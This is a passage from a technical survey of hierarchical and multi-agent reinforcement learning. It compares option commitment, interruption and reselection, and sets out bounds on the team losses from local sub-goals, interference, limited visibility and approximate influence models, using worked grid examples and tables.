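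Learned options can also lose value by merging behaviours that an agent needs to keep apart. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for this. From any given state, two targets may share an option only if the same primitive actions are optimal for both. An earlier method, HIQL, can fail this test because it learns its options from state values. On the meeting grid, cells five steps north and five steps south are equally far away, so they can have the same value, but they require opposite moves. Wibault and colleagues prove that options pass the test if they preserve the exact value of every primitive action for every target.

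More computation can't make up for a missing option. The planner in *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) estimates the value of plans by sampling what an agent might observe. More samples make the estimates more accurate, but the plan's value may still be substantially below the optimum, because the planner searches only policies built from the chosen macro-actions.

### Stopping when something better appears

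Commitment causes a separate loss, and Sutton and colleagues show how to reduce it without planning again. Suppose an agent follows a policy $\mu$ that chooses among options, and knows the value $Q^\mu(s,o)$ of continuing with option $o$ in state $s$. The value of choosing again is

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{o'} \mu(s,o')\,Q^\mu(s,o').$$

The agent now stops an option whenever $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$ and otherwise behaves as before. This behaviour is at least as good as the old in every state, and strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption (the *interruption theorem*).

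The proof starts with an agent that interrupts at most once and then returns to its old behaviour. If it never has a reason to interrupt, its behaviour doesn't change. If it does, its expected return from that state rises from $Q^\mu(s,o)$ to $V^\mu(s)$. One interruption therefore can't lower the expected return, and the same argument applies to each further interruption.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that crosses an open area by moving from landmark to landmark. Each of its seven controllers takes it straight to one landmark and works only within a certain distance of that landmark. The best route that visits every chosen landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent interrupts controllers to switch to the next one early, it cuts corners and needs 474. The best route with primitive actions takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 extra steps.

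Interruption can save more time when an option ends in a state that is a poor starting point for the next one. In a second example, a mass must move from position 0 to position 2, using one controller that brings it to rest at position 1 and another that brings it to rest at position 2. If the first option runs to completion, the mass brakes almost to a standstill halfway and the whole trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption.

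Sutton and colleagues say this improvement takes almost no extra computation, because the agent only compares values that the planner has already computed. But the planner computed those values for an agent that finishes its options, so comparing them can miss a much better plan.

### A policy trained to commit

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss from commitment into two parts. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from completing every option instead of reselecting at every step. *Policy suboptimality* is the further loss from training the policy for an agent that completes its options.

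Their example is a grid with an obstacle in the centre, so an agent must reach the goal by a corridor on the left or right. The left route takes 12 steps and the right 14. Each option takes the agent to a sub-goal five steps away in one direction or the other. Each route also has a corner where the agent has a 50% chance of jumping ahead. On the left, the jump carries it one cell past its first sub-goal. On the right, the corner is one step from the start, and the jump carries it to the far end of the corridor, five steps from the goal.

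With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the expected returns are:

| Policy | Completes every option | Reselects at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for an agent that completes options (left route) | −12 | −11 |
| Best for an agent that reselects (right route) | −14 | −8 |

A committed agent gains nothing from either jump, because on the left it must step back to the sub-goal it has just passed, and on the right it must walk back four cells. It therefore does best on the left, where it always needs 12 steps. If the agent follows the same policy but reselects its option at every step, it continues forward after a jump. This saves two steps half the time, so the average falls to 11 steps.

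The right route is better still for an agent that can reselect. If the jump fails, the agent steps off the corner and back onto it to try again. It needs one step to reach the corner, an average of two more for failed attempts, and five from the end of the corridor to the goal, or eight in total. An agent with the first policy never finds this route, because the left route has the higher value when options run to completion.

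The execution loss is therefore 1 point and the policy loss is 3. Liu and Jing show that −8 is also the best return with primitive actions, so the limited set of options causes no loss in this example. The table also shows that an agent that trained for reselection but has to complete its options earns −14, less than an agent that trained to complete them.

### When reselection is safe

Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always have this order in a two-level hierarchy, where one policy chooses among options and each option chooses primitive actions. The proof requires a Markov environment, bounded rewards, and at least some fixed chance of the task ending at every step, which plays the same role as discounting. The grid example doesn't meet this last condition, so they calculate its returns directly. The comparison also holds the options fixed and assumes that the policy choosing among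 them is optimal for the way the agent ran them in training.

That last assumption matters because an optimal policy always chooses the highest-valued option, which is worth at least as much as the one already running. A poorly trained policy might replace a good option with a worse one. The running option must also be among the available choices, so the guarantee doesn't cover options that an agent can't restart partway, such as lifting a box.

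With three or more levels, even an optimal top-level policy may do worse by reselecting. Suppose a robot's top level chooses which depot to clear, its middle level chooses which box to push, and its lowest level does the pushing. The top level's reward is highest for an urgent box, while the middle level's reward is the same for every box it removes. The robot enters a depot, sees only the urgent box and starts to push it. It then passes another box that is closer to the exit.

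If the robot now remakes all its decisions, the top level chooses the same depot, but the middle level switches to the closer box. The robot would have earned more by finishing with the urgent box, but the top level can't make it do so because it can choose only depots. Liu and Jing give an abstract counterexample of this type. Their theorem covers deeper hierarchies only if every subtask available at a lower level is also available to the top level.

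### Why agents should still commit while they learn

Reselection also helped in experiments where agents had to learn their options. Liu and Jing used two versions of the four-room grid in which some moves went wrong. In one, the agent could "slip" to a random neighbouring cell. In the other, it could also jump to a random free cell anywhere on the grid. The table shows average steps to the goal after about 1,000 training episodes, when each random event had a probability of one third.

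| Random event | Options | Completes every option | Same policy, reselects | Options fixed, then retrained to reselect | Trained for reselection throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 104.9 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |

Reselection alone saved between 14% and 20% of the steps, and training for it saved more. Results varied widely between runs, especially with four options. The last column overstates the policy loss because its agents learned different options as well as a different way of choosing among them. The column before it is closer to the theorem's comparison.

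In tests with simulated robots, reselection helped more when the task was less predictable. It raised one robot's success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% in a randomised navigation task, but only from 91.7% to 94.0% in the ordinary version. On a running task, continuing to train with reselection raised the average reward by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, but these gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

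Agents that reselected an option at every step from the start of training did worse. By completing an option, an agent reaches states it would rarely reach by choosing separately at each step, and the option gets a full stretch of experience to learn from. If the agent keeps switching, each option's experience ends early.

The most successful agents therefore completed their options while collecting experience but learned values for an agent that reselects. For ordinary option values, the learning target after one step is

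$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\right],$$

because the agent keeps option $o$ unless it terminates. The target for reselection is simply

$$r + \gamma\max_{o'}Q(s',o').$$

The agent can compute both from the same experience, so it can explore with long options and still learn how to act without committing to them.

### What reselection costs a team

Liu and Jing study a single agent, so the following claims about teams are inferences. If every agent sees the joint state, their theorem and the interruption theorem also hold for the team, because a planner can treat the team as one agent and each joint option as one of its options. If each agent sees only its own cell, it can't compare $Q(s,o)$ with $V(s)$, as reselection requires, because both values depend on the joint state. It would need its partner's current position at every step. Reducing the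 loss from commitment therefore requires more communication, unless the agents can observe one another.

Goldman and Zilberstein's meeting experiment gives a sense of how much is lost. In the runs with a deadline, free communication at every step gained 8.1 points over silence and took about 31 exchanges per run, so communicating that often would be worthwhile only if each exchange lowered the score by less than about 0.26 points.

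Agents would send fewer messages if they reported only surprises. On the left route in Liu and Jing's grid, reselection helps only after a jump, which happens half the time, and it then saves two steps. If the agent had to inform a partner before changing course, a message sent only after a jump would be worthwhile as long as the penalty for sending it was below 2 points. Sending one at every step would take about 11 messages to gain an average of one point. But an agent in a team must also judge which surprises matter to its partner, and that may depend on where the partner is.

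The theorems' guarantee does not hold for agents that reselect separately without communicating. Suppose agent A is heading for the north-east corner and agent B for the south-east corner. Either could correct the mistake by switching to the other's corner, but if both switch, they still end up apart.

### What the team gains in return

These losses are measured against the best possible policy, which planners often can't find in a large problem. On Amato and colleagues' small meeting benchmark, planning with options did slightly better than approximate planning with primitive actions. An optimal planner with primitive actions could handle up to 30 steps, and over those shorter horizons all the methods achieved about the same reward. Restricting agents to options therefore lost almost nothing on this benchmark, which suited options unusually well.

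Options also make a plan's value more predictable. Sutton and colleagues point out that if the model of each option is correct, the agent will achieve the value $V^*_O$ that the planner calculated. Planning methods that simplify a problem by merging states generally don't guarantee this. The gain in planning speed is harder to measure. Jinnai and colleagues count rounds of value iteration, which leaves out the extra time each round takes when there are more options to compare.

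Options can speed up an agent's early learning but limit how well it eventually performs. When Sutton and colleagues trained an agent that had only hallway options, it reached a goal in the middle of a room much sooner in the first episodes than an agent with primitive actions, but did worse in the long run. The best it could do was walk between hallways until a faulty move happened to take it to the goal. An agent with both hallway options and primitive actions kept most of the early advantage and could also learn the direct route.

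### How long should an option be?

Longer options make it easier to plan for distant goals but blur differences between nearby states. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, calculate this trade-off for agents that learn from recorded experience. Suppose a value function treats $k$ primitive steps as one transition and discounts once per transition. For a goal $d$ steps away, moving $\Delta$ steps closer raises the value by approximately

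$$\gamma^{(d-\Delta)/k}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta/k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first factor is close to zero if the goal is many transitions away, and the second is close to zero if the progress is only a small part of one transition. If the increase is smaller than the error in the learned values, the agent can't tell whether a sub-goal brings it closer to the goal.

The next table applies the formula to one step of progress with $\gamma = 0.95$.

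| Distance to the goal | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.377 | 0.168 | 0.049 |
| 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.074 | 0.040 |

The best $k$ is approximately $-d\ln\gamma$, so it grows in proportion to the distance $d$ to the goal. For $\gamma = 0.95$, the best $k$ is about 1 for a goal 20 steps away and about 5 for a goal 100 steps away.

Dutenhefner and colleagues tested this on simulated mazes by measuring how well each value function ranked sub-goals by actual progress. The best $k$ increased with distance in every maze, peaking at 3 for a four-legged robot and at 13 for a humanoid. Their own method learns values for many lengths at once and gives most weight to those that show the clearest progress. Its average success rate across a set of navigation and manipulation tasks was 7 percentage points higher than the best fixed-$k$ method's and 25 points higher than HIQL's.

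These results concern the timescale on which an agent evaluates sub-goals, which can differ from how long it commits to one. In these experiments, the sub-goals were a fixed number of steps ahead, whatever the value of $k$. Wibault and colleagues also separate the two, training with options of a fixed length but letting their agent choose a new option at every step when it acts. They suggest an ideal length of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$, so that an option covers as much of the future as its own policy takes into account, but the recorded data limits them to shorter options.

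How long a team should commit before choosing again depends on the penalty for communicating as well as the distance between agents. Goldman and Zilberstein's agents, starting the same distance apart, planned to wait much longer before their first exchange when the penalty was higher.

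## What is lost when agents pursue local sub-goals without tracking the joint state?

An agent that reselects its options at every step needs to know where its teammates are. Agents that pursue local sub-goals usually learn this only when they next exchange positions, and some never learn it. The team can then lose reward in three ways. One agent may get in another's way. An agent may act on an old report of its partner's position. And if the reward depends on what the agents achieve together, the goals that look best to each agent may combine poorly.

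Old information about the joint state does harm only if the agents can interfere with one another or the team's reward isn't a sum of individual rewards.

Several papers prove limits on these losses, but they measure the losses against different benchmarks. The most demanding is the *joint-state optimum*, the most that the team could earn if every agent always saw the joint state. A plan can be close to the best of its kind and still earn much less than this optimum.

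### How interference adds up to 2TΔ

Goldman and Zilberstein's algorithm for choosing local goals and working periods plans each agent's route as if the agent were alone. Their bound covers the case where the routes interfere. Let $C_1(s \to g_1 \mid g_2)$ be agent 1's expected cost of reaching goal $g_1$ from joint state $s$ while agent 2 heads for $g_2$. The most that a change in agent 2's goal can add to this cost is

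$$\Delta_1 = \max_{s,\,g_1,\,g_2,\,g_2'}\left[C_1(s \to g_1 \mid g_2') - C_1(s \to g_1 \mid g_2)\right].$$

$\Delta_2$ is the same quantity for agent 2, and $\Delta$ is the larger of the two. In the printed formula, every path starts in the initial state, but the argument holds only if the maximum is taken over all states, because agents receive new goals wherever they are.

Goldman and Zilberstein describe an agent that must cross a grid from (0, 0) to (9, 9) while its partner collects rocks and uses them to block squares. If the partner aims to block every square in the even rows, the first agent's cost depends heavily on which squares are still open.

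They argue for the bound in two sentences. To spell it out, let $\sigma$ be an assignment of goals and periods, $J(\sigma)$ its actual expected cost, and $\hat J(\sigma)$ the cost that the planner computes when it ignores interference. Suppose that interference never helps an agent, and that the planner's figure for each route is correct when the partner keeps out of the way. Each time the agents receive new goals, each of them then pays at most $\Delta$ more than planned. They receive new goals at most $T$ times, once per step, and there are two agents, so

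$$\hat J(\sigma) \le J(\sigma) \le \hat J(\sigma) + 2T\Delta.$$

Let $\hat\sigma$ be the assignment that the planner chooses and $\sigma^*$ the one that is really best. The planner chose $\hat\sigma$ because its computed cost was lowest, so

$$J(\hat\sigma) \le \hat J(\hat\sigma) + 2T\Delta \le \hat J(\sigma^*) + 2T\Delta \le J(\sigma^*) + 2T\Delta.$$

The benchmark is $\sigma^*$, the best plan over the goals and periods the designer allowed, not the joint-state optimum. If the designer allows only the four corners of the meeting grid as goals, the bound doesn't include what the team loses by not meeting in the middle.

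$\Delta$ also misses two kinds of interference. First, if agent 2 blocks a corridor whichever goal it pursues, changing its goal makes no difference and $\Delta$ is 0, but the planner still underestimates agent 1's cost. Second, $\Delta$ counts only the cost to the delayed agent. Suppose the team earns 100 points if agent 1 gets through the corridor by step 7, and a blockage delays it from step 6 to step 8. $\Delta$ includes the agent's two extra steps but not the 100 points the team loses.

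### When the bound says nothing

In the same corridor without the bonus, a blockage lengthens agent 1's path from 6 steps to 8, so $\Delta = 2$. Over a horizon of 10 steps, the bound is $2 \times 10 \times 2 = 40$. But two agents that each lose one point per step can lose at most 20 points in 10 steps, so the bound holds whatever they do.

A longer horizon doesn't make the bound more informative. At one point per step, the two agents can lose at most $2T$ points in total, so a bound of $2T\Delta$ is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 1, meaning that interference delays an agent by less than one step on average. If the partner blocked the corridor just one time in ten, $\Delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would be 4 points out of a possible 20.

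Part of the looseness comes from the factor $T$, which allows for new goals at every step. If the agents work for five steps between exchanges, they receive goals only twice in 10 steps, and the same argument gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. Interference therefore seems to matter less when agents work for longer between exchanges, though they then have older information about each other.

### Independent agents can still lose

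When transitions and observations are independent, $\Delta$ is 0 and the bound guarantees the best available choice of goals and periods. The agents may still do much worse than a team that always knows the joint state.

In the meeting experiment, agents cannot obstruct one another. Yet by Goldman and Zilberstein's figures, when the success probability is 0.2, using a fixed meeting point has a 67% higher cost than communicating freely.

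That percentage is too high because the two figures come from different setups. In their 2004 simulations with a deadline, agents that did not communicate lost only 13% more than agents with free communication.

The loss arises because agents with a fixed meeting point can't adjust to how many of their moves happen to succeed. If each move succeeds with probability 0.2, the distance an agent has covered after $t$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16t}$ cells, as long as it hasn't arrived. That is 1.2 cells after 9 steps and 2.4 cells after 36. If moves never failed, each agent could work out its partner's position exactly, even from an old report.

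The loss can be larger in other problems. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' air and sea evacuation problem, never sharing observations halved the team's value over seven steps.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

Local planning is safer when teammates can partly replace one another. Suppose drones monitor roads for traffic. A second drone over the same road adds little, because the first has already collected most of the information. Such a reward is *submodular*, which means that an extra contribution $x$ never becomes more valuable when the team has already done more. For any two sets of contributions with $B \subseteq B'$,

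$$F(B \cup \{x\}) - F(B) \ge F(B' \cup \{x\}) - F(B').$$

Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, use this property to guarantee a fraction of the best possible reward. The guarantee requires that agents move independently and that more visits never reduce the reward. The planner fixes one agent's policy at a time, rewarding each new agent only for what it adds to the work of the agents already planned. During the run, each agent acts on its own current state and its last $m$ states, without information about its teammates.

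Suppose drone 1 can monitor road X or road Y, drone 2 can reach only X, and each road is worth one point. The planner starts with drone 1, for which the roads are equally good. If the planner picks X for drone 1, drone 2 can add nothing, and the team earns one point instead of two.

When rewards simply add up over time, the team can't do worse than this half, apart from an error that shrinks as the planner uses more samples. When earlier visits reduce the value of later ones, the guaranteed fraction is

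$$\frac{1 - c_m}{2 - c_m},$$

where $c_m$ measures how much visits more than $m$ steps ago can reduce the value of a visit now. In the traffic problem, a road's value drops to zero when a drone monitors it and then recovers at rate $\beta$, which gives $c_m = e^{-\beta(m+1)}$. With $\beta = 0.4$, agents that remember no earlier states are sure of 25% of the optimum, and agents that remember three are sure of 44%.

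The benchmark is strong because it lets every agent act on the whole team's history, so no plan could do better even if it always tracked the joint state. Some further condition on the reward is still needed, because under standard complexity assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for submodular rewards in general, even for a single agent whose moves never fail.

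In tests on a 20 by 20 road grid, the method did better than its guarantee might suggest. Zolfimoselo and colleagues compared it with joint policies, which were learned by trial and error and used the state of the whole team. Given the same computing time, the two earned similar amounts with up to 6 drones, and the local policies earned more with 10 or more. With 20 times as much computing time, the joint policies earned up to 6% more for teams of up to 15, but still earned less with 30. The joint policies may not have been optimal, so the comparison doesn't measure the full loss from planning locally. It does show that the joint state is of limited use to a large team that can't compute a good policy from it.

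This guarantee doesn't cover the meeting problem, because an agent in the north-east corner contributes nothing until its partner arrives, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. In the box-pushing task of Xiao and colleagues, a small box was worth 10 points and the large box, which needed two robots, was worth 100. A planner that chose one robot's plan at a time would send the first to a small box, since it could earn nothing from the large box alone, and then send the second to the other small box. The team would earn 20 points instead of 100, well below half.

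### Adding a little interference

Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, also assume diminishing returns but allow agents to interfere. They measure interference one step at a time. Let $\mu_i$ be the probability distribution over agent $i$'s next state, given its own state and action and everything the other agents are doing. A problem is *δ-transition dependent* if changing what the others do never moves this distribution by more than $\delta$:

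$$\lVert \mu_i - \mu_i' \rVert_{TV} \le \delta.$$

The subscript stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Transition independence is the case $\delta = 0$.

The measure takes the worst case at every step. If a partner can shut a door completely, and a move through the open door succeeds with probability 0.8, then $\delta$ is at least 0.8, even if the partner almost never shuts the door. Goldman and Zilberstein's $\Delta$ would be small here, because it averages over what happens on the way to a goal.

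Their algorithm first builds an approximate model in which each agent moves independently, by averaging over what the others might do. The agents then take turns. Each one finds its best policy while the others keep theirs, and the process stops when no agent can improve its average reward by more than a chosen margin. With that margin set to zero, the guarantee for a team of $m$ agents is

$$J(\pi^*) \le J(\hat\pi) + \hat J(\hat\pi) + 4R_{\max}\bar\lambda m\delta.$$

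Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy the algorithm finds, $J$ is the average reward per step in the real problem, $\hat J$ is the same average in the approximate model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The factor $\bar\lambda$ is larger when the team's starting state affects its later states for longer, and it is 1 when that effect disappears after a single step. The proof also assumes that the long-run frequency of each joint state doesn't depend on the starting state.

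When $\delta = 0$, the real and approximate models agree, and the team earns at least half of $J(\pi^*)$. The benchmark $\pi^*$ is the best combination of *local* policies, in which each agent acts only on its own state and the state of the shared environment. Even without interference, this guarantee is therefore weaker than the one-half guarantee of Zolfimoselo and colleagues.

When agents interfere with each other, the last term soon dominates. In one experiment, patrol units tried to catch intruders, and two units that chose the same location reduced each other's chance of getting there from 0.90 to 0.81, a $\delta$ of about 0.09. For three units with $\bar\lambda = 1$, the last term is 1.08 times the largest possible reward, so the inequality holds for any policy.

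The actual results were far better, and here Sahabandu and colleagues did compare with the joint-state optimum. The patrol units earned at least 99.8% of it in every test. In a second task, robots on a grid tried to cover targets and could crowd one another:

| Robots and targets | Grid | Share of the joint-state optimum | Time, local policies (s) | Time, joint state (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 by 3 | 93.7% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
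| 3 and 1 | 3 by 3 | 91.3% | 6.5 | 24.1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 by 4 | 95.2% | 41.9 | 446 |
| 2 and 2 | 10 by 10 | 100% | 56.9 | 451 |

For a given number of robots, the loss shrank as the grid grew and the robots met less often. With two robots, planning with local policies was slower than joint-state planning on the 3 by 3 grid but took about an eighth of the time on the 10 by 10 grid. The memory saving was greater. For two robots and one target on a 10 by 10 grid, the joint-state planner needed about 1.29 GB and the local planner 1.45 MB.

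### When distant teammates hardly matter

Unlike robots, traffic lights don't move, and each junction mainly affects its neighbours. An agent in such a network can ignore distant teammates for a time, because their influence must pass through the agents in between.

Suppose each agent acts on its own state, its next state depends only on itself and its neighbours, and its reward lies between 0 and $\bar r$. A change more than $k$ links away can't affect its reward for at least $k+1$ steps. Only the rewards after that can differ, so the change alters the agent's expected discounted reward by at most

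$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}.$$

This is an instance of the *exponential decay property*, which *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) uses to justify estimating each agent's values from its neighbourhood alone. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves decay at rate $\gamma$ for agents that also act on their neighbours' states.

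The decay is slow when agents give distant rewards a lot of weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 20. Ignoring teammates more than 10 links away can change the estimate by up to 11.4, and reducing that maximum error to 0.11 requires a radius of about 100 links. In some problems, influence may fade faster than discounting requires. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) considers a setting without discounting and relies on an additional condition to ensure that influence decays at all.

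The property concerns the value of a given policy, so it doesn't by itself show that local policies are nearly optimal. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the gap between the best centralised policy and policies that use information only from within a set number of links, provided that influence decays in suitable ways.

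### Moving agents that see only nearby teammates

Robots moving on a grid have no fixed neighbours, so *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) defines influence by distance. Agents move independently, by at most one unit per step. They affect each other's rewards only within a distance $R$, for example by colliding, and can communicate within a larger distance $V$. Messages can pass along a chain of agents, so every agent in a connected group knows the whole group's state.

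Two agents that are out of contact are more than $V$ apart. Each step brings them closer by at most 2, so they can't affect each other's rewards for the next

$$c = \left\lfloor\frac{V-R}{2}\right\rfloor$$

steps. Each group can therefore ignore everyone else for that long. DeWeese and Qu turn this into three policies that need no information from outside the group. The one with the tightest guarantee plans $c$ steps ahead, takes the first step of that plan and then plans again. Its loss is at most

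$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{c+1}\,\tilde r,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the team can receive in one step. The benchmark is the joint-state optimum, so this result addresses the full loss from limited information.

They also prove a lower bound. For suitable visibility distances, there are problems in which *every* policy based on the current state of each group loses at least

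$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\gamma^{c+2}}{1-\gamma}\,\tilde r.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the upper bound is only about 4.2 times the lower one, so a better proof couldn't improve it much without further assumptions. But the upper bound is weak at ordinary distances. It guarantees a loss below $\tilde r$, a twentieth of the most the team could earn, only if $V$ exceeds $R$ by at least 142 cells, while agents on a 10 by 10 grid are never more than 18 cells apart. When $c = 4$, the lower bound implies that some teams lose at least 7.35 times $\tilde r$, more than a third of the maximum.

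The meeting problem fits this model if the team earns a point for each step the agents spend in the same cell and nothing otherwise, which makes $R = 0$. It also shows what such a policy can miss. Suppose the agents start in opposite corners, can see each other only within 9 cells, and never fail to move as intended. With $\gamma = 0.95$, agents that meet halfway after 9 steps earn 12.6. But if a policy plans only 4 steps ahead, no reward is within its horizon, so moving has no advantage over staying put. If both agents stay put, they earn nothing. If they had agreed beforehand to go to a central cell, they would have earned the full 12.6, even though they couldn't see each other at the start. A shared sub-goal can thus replace information that the agents lack.

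Memory can also help. When visibility is small, DeWeese and Qu's original policies often leave agents stuck, a problem they call *Penalty Jittering*. An agent might back away from a teammate to avoid a collision, lose sight of it, forget it and walk straight back. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) gives agents a "thinking radius" that can be much larger than their range of vision. Within it, agents estimate the positions of teammates they can't see, either from past observations or by placing them at random. The new policies have similar worst-case guarantees but can avoid getting stuck, and under some conditions one of them matches the joint-state optimum. The 2025 model also allows nearby agents to affect one another's movements, so a collision can stop a robot instead of only incurring a penalty.

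None of these policies commits to an option, but the calculation of $c$ suggests when commitment is safe. If $V$ exceeds $R$ by at least $2k$, no unseen agent can affect the team's reward during a $k$-step option. An agent with five-step options would need to see at least 10 cells beyond the distance at which teammates matter.

### Predicting how teammates will affect an agent

An agent may not need to know where its teammates are if it can predict how they will affect it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who needs to know roughly when the food will be ready, but not how the cook prepares it.

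*Influence-based abstraction* builds a small model for one agent while its teammates' policies stay fixed. For example, a planetary rover might move more reliably when a satellite sends it a route plan. The satellite's decision may depend on its battery and on other rovers, but these affect this rover only through whether a plan arrives. The rover's model therefore contains its position, whether it has a plan, and the history of when plans arrived, which helps to predict the next one.

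In general, let $x$ be the local state, $y$ the outside events that directly affect it, and $d$ the part of the local history that helps to predict them. The *influence* $I(y \mid d)$ is the probability of each outside event given that history. The part of the local state that outside events affect, $x_{\text{dest}}$, then changes according to

$$P(x_{\text{dest}}' \mid x, d, a) = \sum_{y} P(x_{\text{dest}}' \mid x, y, a)\, I(y \mid d).$$

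Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if $I$ is exact, the agent's best policy in this small model is also its best response in the full problem, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the joint state. But an exact $I$ is usually too hard to compute, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with time.

A learned approximation $\hat I$ is more practical. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, prove that over a horizon of $h$ steps with rewards of size at most $|R|$, an agent that plans with $\hat I$ loses at most

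$$2h^2|R|\,\max_{t,\,d}\,\lVert I^t(\cdot \mid d) - \hat I^t(\cdot \mid d)\rVert_1,$$

where the last factor adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities. They prove this for agents that can see their whole local state.

Like $2T\Delta$, the bound quickly becomes loose. Over 10 steps with a reward of −1 or 0 per step, an agent can't lose more than 10 points, and the bound reaches 10 if, after any possible history, the agent's estimate of whether a plan will arrive is off by 2.5 percentage points. Congeduti and colleagues think the maximum over histories may be too cautious, and they can't compute it for large problems. In their tests with the rover, traffic lights and a pair of firefighters, the *average* prediction error was a useful guide. Policies improved as it fell, and the rover's was close to optimal after six rounds of training.

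The benchmark is again limited, because a best response is only the best that one agent can do while its teammates carry on as before. Suppose both robots in the box-pushing task are heading for small boxes, each can predict the other perfectly, and neither can gain by switching to the large box alone. The loss under the bound is then zero, even though the team earns 20 points when it could earn 100.

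To escape such traps, a planner has to change several policies together. Oliehoek and colleagues describe *influence search*, which looks for the best combination of influences instead of policies. Many satellite policies lead to the same pattern of route plans, so there may be far fewer combinations of influences to try than combinations of policies. A planner can also use influence to check a plan produced by any method. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015) splits a large team problem into small ones and assumes in each that the rest of the team behaves as helpfully as possible, which gives an upper limit on the team's reward. If the limit is 100 and a plan's reward is 80, the plan achieves at least 80% of the optimum.

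### Which guarantees cover sub-goals?

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Benchmark | What agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and Zilberstein | A partner's goal has little effect on the cost of a path | Best plan over the given goals and periods | Goal-oriented options |
| Sahabandu and colleagues | Little interference at any step; diminishing returns | Best local policies | Single actions |
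| DeWeese and Qu | Agents affect rewards only at short range and communicate at longer range | Joint-state optimum | Single actions |
| Zolfimoselo and colleagues | Independent movement; diminishing returns | Best policy that uses the whole team's history | Single actions, with a short memory |
| Congeduti and colleagues | Accurate predictions of outside influence | One agent's best response | Single actions |

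Only Goldman and Zilberstein's bound covers agents that choose among sub-goals. The influence results allow teammates to follow any fixed policy based on their histories, including one that uses options, but the agent responding to them still chooses single actions.

To bound the whole loss from local sub-goals, we would have to add three gaps: the loss from using options when every agent sees the joint state, the further loss when agents learn the joint state only at exchanges, and the loss from planning those exchanges and goals as if the agents couldn't interfere with each other. $2T\Delta$ addresses only the third gap. For the second, DeWeese and Qu's lower bound suggests that no general guarantee can be small when agents see only a short distance, unless it uses something more specific about the task, such as a meeting place that every agent knows in advance.
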